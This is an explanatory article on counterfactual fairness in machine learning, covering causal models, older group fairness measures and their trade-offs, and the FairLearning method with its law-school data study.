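# Counterfactual Fairness and Counterfactual Invariance in Machine Learning

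## Causal models, counterfactuals and the older fairness measures

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions about people, such as credit scores, insurance prices and estimates of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the standard for machine learning. Counterfactual invariance extends this requirement to any attribute that should not affect a prediction. For instance, a program that judges whether a film review is favorable should not change its classification merely because the film belongs to another genre.

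An applicant for a loan or a university place might ask whether their score would have been different had they been of another race or sex. This question concerns one person in a situation that never occurred, so records of past applicants don't contain the answer. Answering it requires a model of how the applicant's data arose.

In the usual notation, A is the protected attribute, X the other inputs, Y the label (the recorded outcome that the predictor is meant to match) and Ŷ the prediction. Deciding which attributes deserve protection is a value judgment made before any of the mathematics.

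### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, giving that variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some background factors. These background factors, called exogenous variables and written U, are unobserved and are not caused by anything else in the model. The model also includes a probability distribution for U, which is the only source of randomness, because once U has a value, the equations determine every observed variable.

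A single test score is enough to show the machinery. Suppose that

X = 70 − 10A + 5U

where A is 0 or 1 according to a person's group, and U follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and is independent of A. Group 0 then averages 70 points and group 1 averages 60, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. U stands for everything else that moves a score, from revision to luck on the day. The numbers are invented, and the equation records the size of the gap without any account of how it came about.

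Every such model has a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here the graph is A → X ← U. A variable's descendants are all the variables it causes, directly or through intermediates. If a university admits people on their score and admission later raises their income, then score, admission and income are all descendants of A, but U is not. The graph shows which variables cause which but leaves out the arithmetic, so it would look the same if the gap were 20 points instead of 10.

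An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an espresso machine to illustrate how intervening differs from observing. The reading on a working barometer reliably indicates the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change that pressure.

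### Abduction, action, prediction

A person with A = 1 scored 65. Calculating what this person would have scored with A = 0 takes three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous variables from what was observed. Since 65 = 70 − 10 + 5U, this person has U = 1.
2. Action: set A to 0 in the model.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U. The result is 70 − 0 + 5 = 75.

The counterfactual score is X(0) = 75, where X(a) is the value X would have taken for the same case if A had been a. If a university admits everyone with at least 70 points, this person was rejected but would have been admitted as a member of the other group.

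Two shortcuts give wrong answers. The first is to flip A in the person's record and leave the score at 65. A member of group 0 who scores 65 has U = −1, one standard deviation below that group's average, but our applicant is one standard deviation above their own group's average, so the edited record describes a different person. The second is to use group 0's average, 70, which ignores the information about this person in their actual score.

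Abduction can leave more than one possible value of U. If the record showed the score of 65 but not the group, and the two groups were equally large, U would be equally likely to be 1 or −1, and X(0) would be equally likely to be 75 or 65. In general, the first step produces a probability distribution over U, and the third step uses it to compute a distribution over the counterfactual value.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example modeled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 plus 0.2 for locals plus an exogenous term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his exogenous term is 0.2 and his income as an immigrant would have been 0.7. The predictor gives the real Bob a 20 percent probability of fraud. It is counterfactually fair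 to him if it gives a similarly low probability for an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

Both answers depend on the equations. Other equations can fit the same records equally well but imply a different counterfactual, and much of the later literature addresses this problem.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, whose account of causation most of this work follows, sorts claims into three levels. In the test-score model they look like this:

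- Association: members of group 0 score ten points higher on average than members of group 1.
- Intervention: setting A to 0 for everybody would produce an average of 70, and setting it to 1 would produce an average of 60.
- Counterfactual: this particular person, who scored 65, would have scored 75.

The first two agree on a gap of ten points only because U is independent of A. The difference between the second and the third is easier to miss. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) illustrate it in *Causal Inference* with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. On average, calling heads rather than tails makes no difference. Given that you called heads and lost, though, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Kaddour and colleagues explain that an interventional calculation uses the distribution of U in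 the whole population, while a counterfactual one uses the distribution of U updated for what happened.

Experiments do not close this gap. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that nobody can take the people who received a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. A trial therefore shows only one of each person's two possible outcomes.

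Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use the levels to determine what a given claim requires. An average effect requires only two separate distributions, the outcomes if everyone had A = 0 and the outcomes if everyone had A = 1, and a randomized experiment supplies both. The share of patients whom a drug harms requires more, because it depends on how each patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it. Randomization does not determine this relation, which is the cross-world dependence. Claims about what would have happened to a named individual require the most, and Wu and Wang put counterfactual fairness in this class. The applicant's question belongs there too.

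### Paths, confounding and selection

Records contain only associations, and two variables can be associated without either causing the other. Causal graphs help identify when this happens. A path in a graph is any sequence of connected variables, whichever way the arrows point, and each path combines one or more of three arrangements of arrows.

In a chain such as A → X → admission, the association between A and admission passes through the middle variable, X. Conditioning on X, which means comparing only cases with the same value of X, blocks the path. If a university decides on the score (X) alone, then admission is independent of group (A) among applicants with the same score.

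A common cause has arrows to two variables and confounds the relationship between them. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the nearly healthy, when both work equally well. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of 100 very ill patients and 80 percent of 100 mildly ill patients recover, whichever treatment they get. The doctor gives the expensive treatment to 90 of the very ill and 10 of the mildly ill, and the cheap one to everyone else. Then 35 of the 100 patients on the expensive treatment recover, against 75 of the 100 on the cheap one. Conditioning on severity blocks the path between treatment and recovery, and the difference vanishes. Confounding also occurs in image collections. Birds live among trees, so photographs of birds tend to contain branches, and a classifier trained on them learns to rely on the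 branches and does worse on birds against other backgrounds.

A common effect, or collider, behaves the opposite way. In A → X ← U, the path is blocked until we condition on X. Suppose a researcher has records only of the people the university admitted, all with 70 points or more. Members of group 0 needed U of at least 0 to get in, and members of group 1 needed U of at least 2. U averages 0 in both groups in the full population, but among those admitted it averages about 0.8 in group 0 and 2.4 in group 1. Selection into the sample alone has created this association between A and U.

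*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the general rule. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S. Conditioning on a later consequence of the test score, such as holding a degree, therefore also opens the path between A and U. This makes "control for everything available" poor advice, because controlling for a common cause removes a spurious association but controlling for a common effect creates one, and only the graph distinguishes the two cases.

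### The group measures

Researchers had several definitions of fairness before the counterfactual one, and none of them requires a causal model. The simplest is fairness through unawareness, under which the predictor does not take the protected attribute as an input:

Ŷ = f(X)

The university with the cutoff of 70 points satisfies this. It admits 50 percent of group 0 and about 2 percent of group 1, and it turns away the applicant who would have scored 75. Removing A accomplishes little when X is a descendant of A, even if no single feature is a strong proxy like a test score. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on these measures, points out that many features that are each only weakly related to sex, such as the entries in a browsing history, can together predict it accurately. A model trained without the attribute will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining features.

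Demographic parity requires that the prediction be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no prediction this means equal rates of acceptance:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A company could meet this requirement by selecting the same proportion of applicants from each of two groups, but choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The applicants chosen carelessly would perform worse and give their group a bad track record.

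Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same label, so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equality of opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only at y = 1. Both measures rely on the label being true of the person, which is a serious weakness when the label itself results from unequal treatment. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records. A clean record may mean only that the police did not catch someone, and they catch more people where they patrol more.

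Calibration within groups applies to predictions in the form of probabilities. Among people in either group who receive the prediction r, a share r should turn out to have the label 1:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = r, A = a) = r, for every r and a

Ordinary training often achieves this approximately, at least when the inputs reveal group membership, so requiring it may change very little. The oldest of these ideas is closely related. In 1966 Anne Cleary, studying the Scholastic Aptitude Test, counted a test as unbiased if knowing a student's group did not improve a linear prediction of the student's grades from the score.

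Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration generally conflict when the groups have different base rates (shares of people with Y = 1). Calibration makes each group's average prediction equal to its base rate, and demographic parity makes the average prediction the same in both groups, so both can hold only if the base rates match. A yes-or-no predictor with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups satisfies equalized odds. If the base rates are 50 percent and 20 percent, it accepts 50 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second, which violates demographic parity. Of the people it accepts, 80 percent in the first group have Y = 1 but only 50 percent in the second. This violates the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration, which requires that people who receive a positive prediction be equally likely to have Y = 1 in both groups.

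The best-known proof, in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), combines calibration with a looser form of equalized odds, which requires only that people with the same label receive the same average score in both groups. Even this combination is possible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its critics showed that Black defendants were more likely than white ones to receive a wrongly high rating. Its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both were right, but because rearrest rates were unequal and prediction was imperfect, no redesign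 of the tool could have met both standards.

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds depends on the label being binary, and it disappears if the predictions are unrelated to the label, though such predictions are useless. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett describe limited settings in which equalized odds is compatible with sufficiency, a condition nearly equivalent to calibration within groups. They also show that, where the data determine the protected attribute, a designer can trade violations of equalized odds against violations of sufficiency along a continuous curve.

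Unawareness concerns a predictor's inputs. The other three measures are associations, which belong to the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. When A, Y and Ŷ are binary, the probabilities of their eight possible combinations determine whether demographic parity, equalized odds and the yes-or-no form of calibration hold. The applicant who scored 65 could not work out the 75 from these probabilities, even knowing all eight exactly.

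## What counterfactual fairness requires

The applicant who scored 65 wanted to know whether membership of the other group would have changed the result. Kusner and colleagues turned that question into a condition on predictors. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible record X = x, A = a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a′ that A can take.

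Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual record, so U has the same distribution on both. Ŷ(a) is the prediction with A at its actual value, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction from the counterfactual inputs, X(a′) and a′. The condition does not involve the label Y, so it does not require accuracy. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later pointed out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that flipping a coin would satisfy the condition.

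In the test-score model, X = 70 − 10A + 5U. Suppose the university's predictor is the score itself. Our applicant has A = 1 and gets 65, but would have got 75 with A = 0, so this predictor fails. Now try

Ŷ = (X − 70 + 10A) / 5

The applicant's actual prediction is (65 − 70 + 10)/5 = 1, and the counterfactual one is (75 − 70 + 0)/5 = 1. The two predictions are equal for every applicant because the formula is the model's equation solved for U. This predictor passes because it uses the protected attribute to subtract the effect of group membership from the score. The predictor that ignores the attribute fails because it can't make that correction without knowing the applicant's group.

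### Inputs that A does not affect

The most direct way to satisfy the condition is to use only variables that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair (A counts here as its own descendant, so it is excluded too).

To see why, take a non-descendant W and hold the exogenous variables at some value u. The equation for W refers to its direct causes, their equations refer to their own causes, and so on. A appears nowhere in this chain, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Setting A to another value replaces only A's own equation, so W does not change. This is true for every u, and therefore for any distribution over u that abduction produces. Any function of non-descendants is therefore unchanged as well.

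The converse is false, because a predictor can use descendants of A and still be counterfactually fair if the effects of A cancel. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a small example in which Z is the attribute that should not matter. Let X = 2Z + N, where Z and N are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1. X is 0 or 1 when Z = 0, and 2 or 3 when Z = 1. If a predictor uses only whether X is even, changing Z with N fixed does not change its output, even though Z causes X.

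A predictor can also treat the actual and counterfactual inputs symmetrically, for instance by averaging them. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes some methods that do this. Our applicant's average of X(0) and X(1) is 70. It would still be 70 if the applicant belonged to group 0, because only the labels "actual" and "counterfactual" would swap.

Such cancellation is fragile. If Z raised X by one instead of two in a few cases, the even-or-odd predictor would change its answer in those cases. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, the models in which a predictor can use a descendant of Z and remain invariant have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over possible models would almost surely not be one of them. Outside those models, if every input is a descendant of Z, only constant predictors are invariant. The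 theorem does not cover continuous test scores, but the formula that recovered U relies on a similarly exact regularity, since the model assumes that group membership changes everyone's score by exactly ten points.

Cancellation can also look objectionable. In an example from Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, women perform one unit better at work than men, and a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. With A = 1 for men, the equations are

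X = −A + U₁ and Y = A + X + U₂

where X is performance and Y is salary. Each employee would earn the same as a member of the other sex, so the salaries meet the criterion despite the executive's bias.

Silva replies that the criterion is meant for predictions, whereas this salary is an existing outcome. The objection would still apply to a predictor of the same form, Ŷ = A + X, but Silva accepts that predictor. It equals U₁, the part of performance that sex did not influence. Anyone who wants women's better performance to count should not require the removal of all influence of sex, and can instead use a path-specific version of the criterion that allows this influence. The equations alone do not show whether the extra unit for men corrects for an irrelevant difference or deprives women of something they earned.

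### The red car

Removing A from the inputs can create unfairness in a world that had none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accident costs, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The graph is A → X ← U → Y, where X is the strength of a driver's preference for red. In linear form,

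X = αA + βU and Y = γU

with A independent of U and no coefficient equal to zero.

Suppose that the insurer fits a linear regression, choosing the coefficients that minimize the average squared error. With X as the only input, the slope is

λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U)

where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. Changing A from a to a′ changes X by α(a′ − a), and so changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a), which is not zero. For a concrete case, let α = β = 1, γ = $100 and v_U = 1, and let the two groups be equally large, so that v_A = 1/4. Then λ = $80. Every member of group 1 faces a premium $80 higher than the same person would have faced in group 0, though race has no effect on anyone's accidents.

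Now let the regression use both X and A. Solving the first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β, so

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

This formula has no error, so the regression finds it, and its output is γU. In the numerical case, the premium is 100X − 100A. The negative coefficient on A subtracts the part of a driver's liking for red that comes from the group and is unrelated to aggression.

### When A affects the outcome

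Including A is no general remedy, though. Kusner and colleagues describe two cases that each add one arrow to the graph.

In the first example, a city predicts arrests, Y, from race, A, and neighborhood, X. Segregated housing makes neighborhood depend on race, and U stands for the socioeconomic conditions and policing practices that affect both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. Heavier policing in some neighborhoods produces more arrests there, which adds an arrow from X to Y. In the second example, a university predicts success after graduation, Y, from gender, A, and academic record, X. Talent, U, affects both the record and later success. Discrimination also affects both, which adds an arrow from A to Y.

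Substituting (X − αA)/β for U again expresses Y exactly in terms of X and A, so in all three cases the regression on X and A reproduces Y:

| Case | Equation for Y | Regression's output, in terms of U and A | Change when A goes from a to a′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | γU | γU | 0 |
| Policing | γU + θX | (γ + βθ)U + αθA | αθ(a′ − a) |
| University | γU + ηA | γU + ηA | η(a′ − a) |

The supplement to the 2017 paper gives different coefficients on U for the policing and university cases, and these do not follow from the equations above. Its terms in A are correct, and so is its conclusion that both predictors fail.

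In the red-car world, A has no effect on Y, so a perfect prediction of Y is fair. In the other two worlds, Y is a descendant of A, so a predictor that matches Y also depends on A and is therefore unfair. In the linear model, the best fair alternative keeps the term in U and replaces A with its population average, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

Kusner and colleagues defend this consequence with a loan example. A qualified person gets a job unless the employer is prejudiced and the person belongs to the disfavored group, and people without jobs are more likely to default. Some applicants in the disfavored group will therefore default who would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group. A bank that predicted perfectly would predict default for such an applicant in the actual world and repayment in the counterfactual one, which violates counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues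 think these predictions should count as unfair, because the applicant defaults as a result of being punished for something outside their control.

That argument is persuasive where the effect of A on Y is an injustice, but the criterion looks too strict where it is not. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, object to demographic parity because it excludes the perfect predictor even when the link between A and Y is unobjectionable. The objection applies to counterfactual fairness too. A doctor estimating the risk of breast cancer should use the patient's sex, but counterfactual fairness with sex as the protected attribute would forbid any estimate that changes with it.

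Even in the loan case, the risk of default is real, and Silva acknowledges that an applicant who gets the loan may struggle with debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, ranking the rest by the fair one, and having governments or charities carry part of the risk. These proposals concern what to do with a prediction, which the definition does not cover.

### Averages, lookalikes and individual cases

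A weaker condition would require only that the average prediction be the same whether everyone had A = a or everyone had A = a′. Kusner and colleagues reject it because opposite harms can cancel out in the average. Suppose half of all applicants would be accepted only as members of group 0, and the other half only as members of group 1. The acceptance rate is 50 percent under either intervention, even though changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision.

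A counterfactually fair predictor can give different results to two people with the same X. Two applicants from different groups who both scored 65 differ in U, so the fair predictor gives them −1 and 1. This gap is not an effect of A on either person, so comparing people with the same X does not test counterfactual fairness. A university that required equal results for the two would again be predicting from X alone, which is not counterfactually fair.

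Conditioning on a person's record, as the definition does, rules out much of the cancellation that an average allows. It does not always rule out all of it. Fawkes and Evans illustrate the gap with

Y = Z XOR U

which equals 1 when exactly one of Z and U is 1. Both are independent fair coin flips. Here Y is the variable whose invariance is in question, so it plays the part of a prediction. Y(0) equals U and Y(1) equals 1 − U, so each is 1 with probability one half, whatever the observed Z. The two distributions are identical, but switching Z changes Y in every single case.

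A stricter definition closes this gap by requiring the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, or "almost surely":

P(Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a′) | X = x, A = a) = 1

For most predictors, the stricter version adds nothing. If Ŷ is a fixed function of X and A, the record determines the actual prediction, so the left side of the original definition puts all its probability on that value, and the right side must do the same. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that equality in distribution implies almost-sure equality when the conditioning variables include the outcome itself. In the XOR example, observing both Y and Z would reveal U and make it certain that the counterfactual Y differs from the actual one.

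The two versions differ when a prediction depends on something outside the record, such as random noise that the predictor adds separately in each world. Kusner and colleagues doubted that such noise would be unfair and kept the distributional version. Silva calls the cases where the versions differ "essentially useless scenarios".

Some recent work nonetheless relies on the distributional reading. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider a student whose coursework depends on gender, underlying ability, and chance disturbances such as a distracting neighbor. They infer the student's ability from the record and hold it fixed, but redraw the disturbances for the counterfactual. A predictor passes if, at each level of ability, its predictions have the same distribution for every gender. The prediction for a particular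 student could still differ between the actual and counterfactual worlds, because the disturbances would differ. This guarantee is weaker than the one our applicant wanted, which held everything in U fixed, including luck.

### Whether causes of A need protection

A cause of a protected attribute A is not a descendant of A, so a predictor may use it. If race is the only protected attribute, a lender could use the race of an applicant's mother and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues argued in 2017 that if this seems counterintuitive, the fault lies in the choice of protected attributes. They wrote that we should typically expect the protected set to include the causes of its members, a property known as ancestral closure.

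Later papers read too much into that remark. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, took closure to be an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) used closure to justify assuming that nothing in the graph causes A. Under that assumption, an analyst can sort every other variable into descendants and non-descendants of A even when the direction of some arrows is unknown. Plecko and Bareinboim criticized the supposed requirement as too stringent. They found that race is associated with age and sex in a well-known COMPAS dataset, and that the dataset lacks measurements of possible common causes.

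Combined with another common assumption, that the exogenous variables are independent of one another, closure makes X(a) independent of A, as if a randomized trial had assigned people to their groups. In Fawkes and colleagues' example of law school applicants, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades would have had the same distribution as those of the women who did apply. But in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education, most of the male applicants would probably not have gone to college had they been born female.

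Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the hours available for study. This person must be exceptional to have reached the point of applying, but the model would treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a model can include the assumption that nobody would have scored lower without the disability. If the prediction rises with both X(a) and X(a′), then a candidate with the disability never receives a lower prediction than a candidate without it who has the same score. So, given a suitable model, predictions that meet the definition can reflect that the applicant is exceptional. This does not settle Fawkes and colleagues' doubt about whether the usual models are suitable, since those models are fitted only to people who applied.

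Silva states categorically that closure "was never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness. The 2017 paragraph grew out of a discussion with conference reviewers, and Silva takes responsibility for its confusing presentation. A modeler who sees the graph may decide to protect some, all or none of the causes of A.

The definition supports Silva's claim, since it places no condition on the causes of A. But this leaves more for the modeler to decide. Plecko and Bareinboim mention redlining, in which lenders turn down applicants because of where they live. Suppose that race and zip code are associated only through a shared historical cause, with no arrow from race to zip code. Then zip code is a non-descendant of race, and a lender who rejects everyone from certain zip codes satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. To prevent this, the modeler has to add zip code, or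 their shared cause, to the protected set.

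## Building a counterfactually fair predictor

A predictor that uses only variables A does not affect is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair, but records about people often contain no such variables. Kusner and colleagues therefore let the predictor use the exogenous variables U, which are never descendants of A. U is unobserved, so the designer has to infer it for every person in the training data and everyone the predictor scores later. This inference is the abduction step, which took one line for the applicant with 65 points but here takes most of the effort in building the predictor.

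### Three levels of assumption

A designer who assumes more causal structure can infer more. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions, each stronger than the last.

Level 1 uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The designer must know which variables those are but does not need to know the equations, so the predictor is fair under any equations consistent with that knowledge. However, it loses the information in the variables that A affects. If a university has only grades and test scores, and race affects all of them, a Level 1 predictor must give everyone the same prediction.

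Level 2 adds latent variables that partly cause the observed ones. For instance, knowledge might raise both grades and test scores, although two equally knowledgeable students can still score differently. The designer specifies a probability distribution for each observed variable given its causes, then uses abduction to infer a distribution over each student's knowledge. The predictor can now use grades and test scores, but only through what they imply about knowledge. The designer must assume that the latent variable exists, that A does not affect it, and that it influences grades and test scores in the specified way.

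Fitting such a model does not confirm that the latent variable is what its name suggests. In a second illustration, Kusner and colleagues modeled 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In their model, race and a single latent factor, labeled "Criminality", jointly caused arrests, searches and the use of force. They acknowledged that this model had no solid theoretical basis. The software would have fitted the same factor under any other label. Silva later said that confusing mathematical constructs with real causes was a very common mistake, which he had made himself, and stressed that Level 2 requires explicit knowledge of the domain.

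Level 3 makes each observed variable a deterministic function of its causes plus an error term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ) + eᵢ

Subtraction then gives the error exactly, and the predictor uses the error as an input. The test-score model has this form, with 5U as the error. Level 3 uses the most information from the record, because it keeps everything in X that the other causes do not explain. It also makes the strongest assumptions. The test-score model, for example, assumes the same ten-point effect on everyone. Whether any data could justify such an equation is a separate problem.

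### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues turn these assumptions into a training procedure called FairLearning. It starts from records (A, X, Y), a causal model, and a predictor g with parameters θ, such as a regression or a neural network. The inputs to g are U and any observed variables W that A does not affect.

1. For each person i in the training data, use the causal model to draw m values of U from P(U | xᵢ, aᵢ). Where this distribution has no convenient formula, a standard sampling technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the draws.
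2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each carrying one of the draws and the same label yᵢ.
3. Choose θ to minimize the total prediction error over the enlarged dataset, Σᵢ Σⱼ loss(yᵢ, g(uᵢⱼ, wᵢ)).
4. For a new person with record (x, a), infer the distribution of U again and report the average prediction, E[g(U, w) | x, a].

The protected attribute and its descendants are used only in steps 1 and 4, as evidence about U. The lender or university therefore has to collect the protected attribute from every applicant. The label can be used to fit the causal model but not to infer a particular person's U, because it is still unknown when the prediction is made.

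Kusner and colleagues argue that inferring the same U for people with the same X, whatever their groups, is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method, pushes its inferences in that direction with a penalty during training. But if two applicants from different groups both scored 65, forcing their inferred values of U together would discard the correction that makes the prediction fair.

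### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey by the Law School Admission Council, which covers 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade (FYA) from race, sex, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). They trained on 80 percent of the students and tested on the rest. Race and sex were the protected attributes. They believed that both affect all the grades and scores, so Level 1 had no usable inputs.

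Their Level 2 model has one latent variable, knowledge (K), which follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of race (R) and sex (S):

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + c₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + c₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(c₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The Poisson distribution describes counts, and here it treats the exam score as one. The "Fair K" predictor infers K and uses nothing else.

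The Level 3 model drops K and gives each score its own error term, as in GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁. The errors must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with each other. To build the "Fair Add" predictor, Kusner and colleagues predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone, kept the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores), and predicted FYA from those.

They compared both with two unfair baselines using root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, where lower is better.

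| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fair K's error is 6.4 percent higher than the Full predictor's, and Fair Add's is 5.2 percent higher. Fair Add is more accurate than Fair K but needs the stronger assumption, and the causal models behind them cannot both be exactly right. In the Level 2 model's Poisson equation, race multiplies the expected exam score, so its effect in points is larger for students with more knowledge. Subtracting a group average cannot remove such an effect, so Fair Add is not exactly fair if the Level 2 model is true.

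The errors in the table come from real students, but the evidence on fairness comes from simulated ones. Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, and simulated students from it, first with their observed race and sex and then with other values. They then plotted how the predictions of the two baselines, Full and Unaware, shifted. Changing race clearly shifted the Full predictor's output and shifted the Unaware predictor's somewhat less. Changing sex had little effect on either because the fitted model's coefficients for men and women were similar, at 0.93 and 1.06 for GPA and 1.1 for both on the exam.

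These plots show only the baselines. Fair K and Fair Add count as fair because of how Kusner and colleagues built them. The plots also compare whole distributions, so they could miss effects that cancel out between individuals. The researchers raised the same objection to fairness on average.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method "obviously" looks good when its assumptions hold. They replied that researchers normally assess causal methods on data simulated from a model the method can represent. In their view, the experiment tests how an algorithm behaves with limited data when the assumptions hold, and checking those assumptions is a separate step with its own literature. This is a reasonable defense of the study as a test of an algorithm, but it gives a real applicant little assurance, because nothing in the fairness check could have shown that the causal model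 was wrong.

### The score that the applicant receives

Even if the causal model is right, FairLearning has a gap between steps 3 and 4. The proof of fairness covers g(U, W), which A does not affect. But the applicant receives a prediction that averages g over the values of U still possible given the applicant's record, which A can affect.

A coin is enough to show this. Let U be a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1, independent of A, and let

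X = U when A = 0, and X = 0 when A = 1

The predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair. Someone with A = 0 and U = 1 has X = 1. We can infer U = 1 from the record, so the reported score is 1. If A had been 1 for this person, X would have been 0 whatever the coin showed, and the reported score would have been 0.5.

The same problem affects everyone in this world, since a person with U = 0 scores 0 with A = 0 and 0.5 with A = 1. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, but a university that admits everyone above 0.6 would accept half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. Scoring people by one random draw of U instead of the average of U would not help, because a person with U = 1 would always score 1 with A = 0, but only half the time with A = 1.

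In the supplement to the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues note that if A and X do not determine U, averaging over U makes the prediction depend on A. They describe this as a difference between individuals, not an effect on any one of them. That is true of Ŷ = U, which has the same value in both worlds, but not of the reported score. The person in the coin example has the same U in both worlds, but a university in the other world would see only the other record, so it could report a different score for the same person.

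Uncertainty about U does not always cause the gap. Suppose that

X = 70 − 10A + 4K + 3E

where K is ability, E is luck, and both follow independent standard normal distributions. The record cannot separate ability from luck. The best estimate of K is 0.16(X − 70 + 10A), which equals 0.16(4K + 3E) and does not change with A. An applicant from group 1 with 65 points gets an estimate of 0.8, and would have got 0.8 with the 75 points they would have scored in group 0. The trouble in the coin example is that A changes how much the record reveals about U. In the law-school model, the GPA equation has the harmless additive form but the Poisson equation does not. Fair K's reported scores may therefore be slightly unfair even if that model is true, and the study does not measure by how much.

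### Holding only part of U fixed

One way to close the gap is to assume only that a known function recovers a student's ability exactly from the record, as Generali Lince and colleagues do. They hold ability fixed and redraw the other disturbances, for which they need no such function. They prove that, under this assumption, counterfactual fairness in their sense is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability.

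Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement, can correct an existing predictor without retraining it. For single numbers, matching percentiles minimizes the average squared change. The method finds a student's percentile among the predicted grades of people with the same ability in the same group, looks up the grade at that percentile for people of that ability in every group, and averages these grades, weighted by group size. If the 80th percentile at some level of ability is 3.5 in one group and 3.1 in another of equal size, students at that percentile in both groups receive 3.3.

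Few students share exactly the same ability, so in practice the method groups them into ability intervals. Students in a narrower interval are more similar, but there are fewer of them. With the best width, the bounds on the remaining unfairness and on the error from estimating the correction shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students used for the correction, so eight times as much data roughly halves both bounds.

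On the law-school data, restricted to Black and white students, the corrected predictor's RMSE was 5.4 percent higher than the uncorrected predictor's, compared with 8.6 percent higher for Fair K. The correction reduced unfairness to about 1 percent of its original level. However, Generali Lince and colleagues inferred each student's ability partly from the first-year grade, which is the outcome being predicted. A school deciding on admissions does not have that grade, so these results do not show what accuracy or fairness it could achieve.

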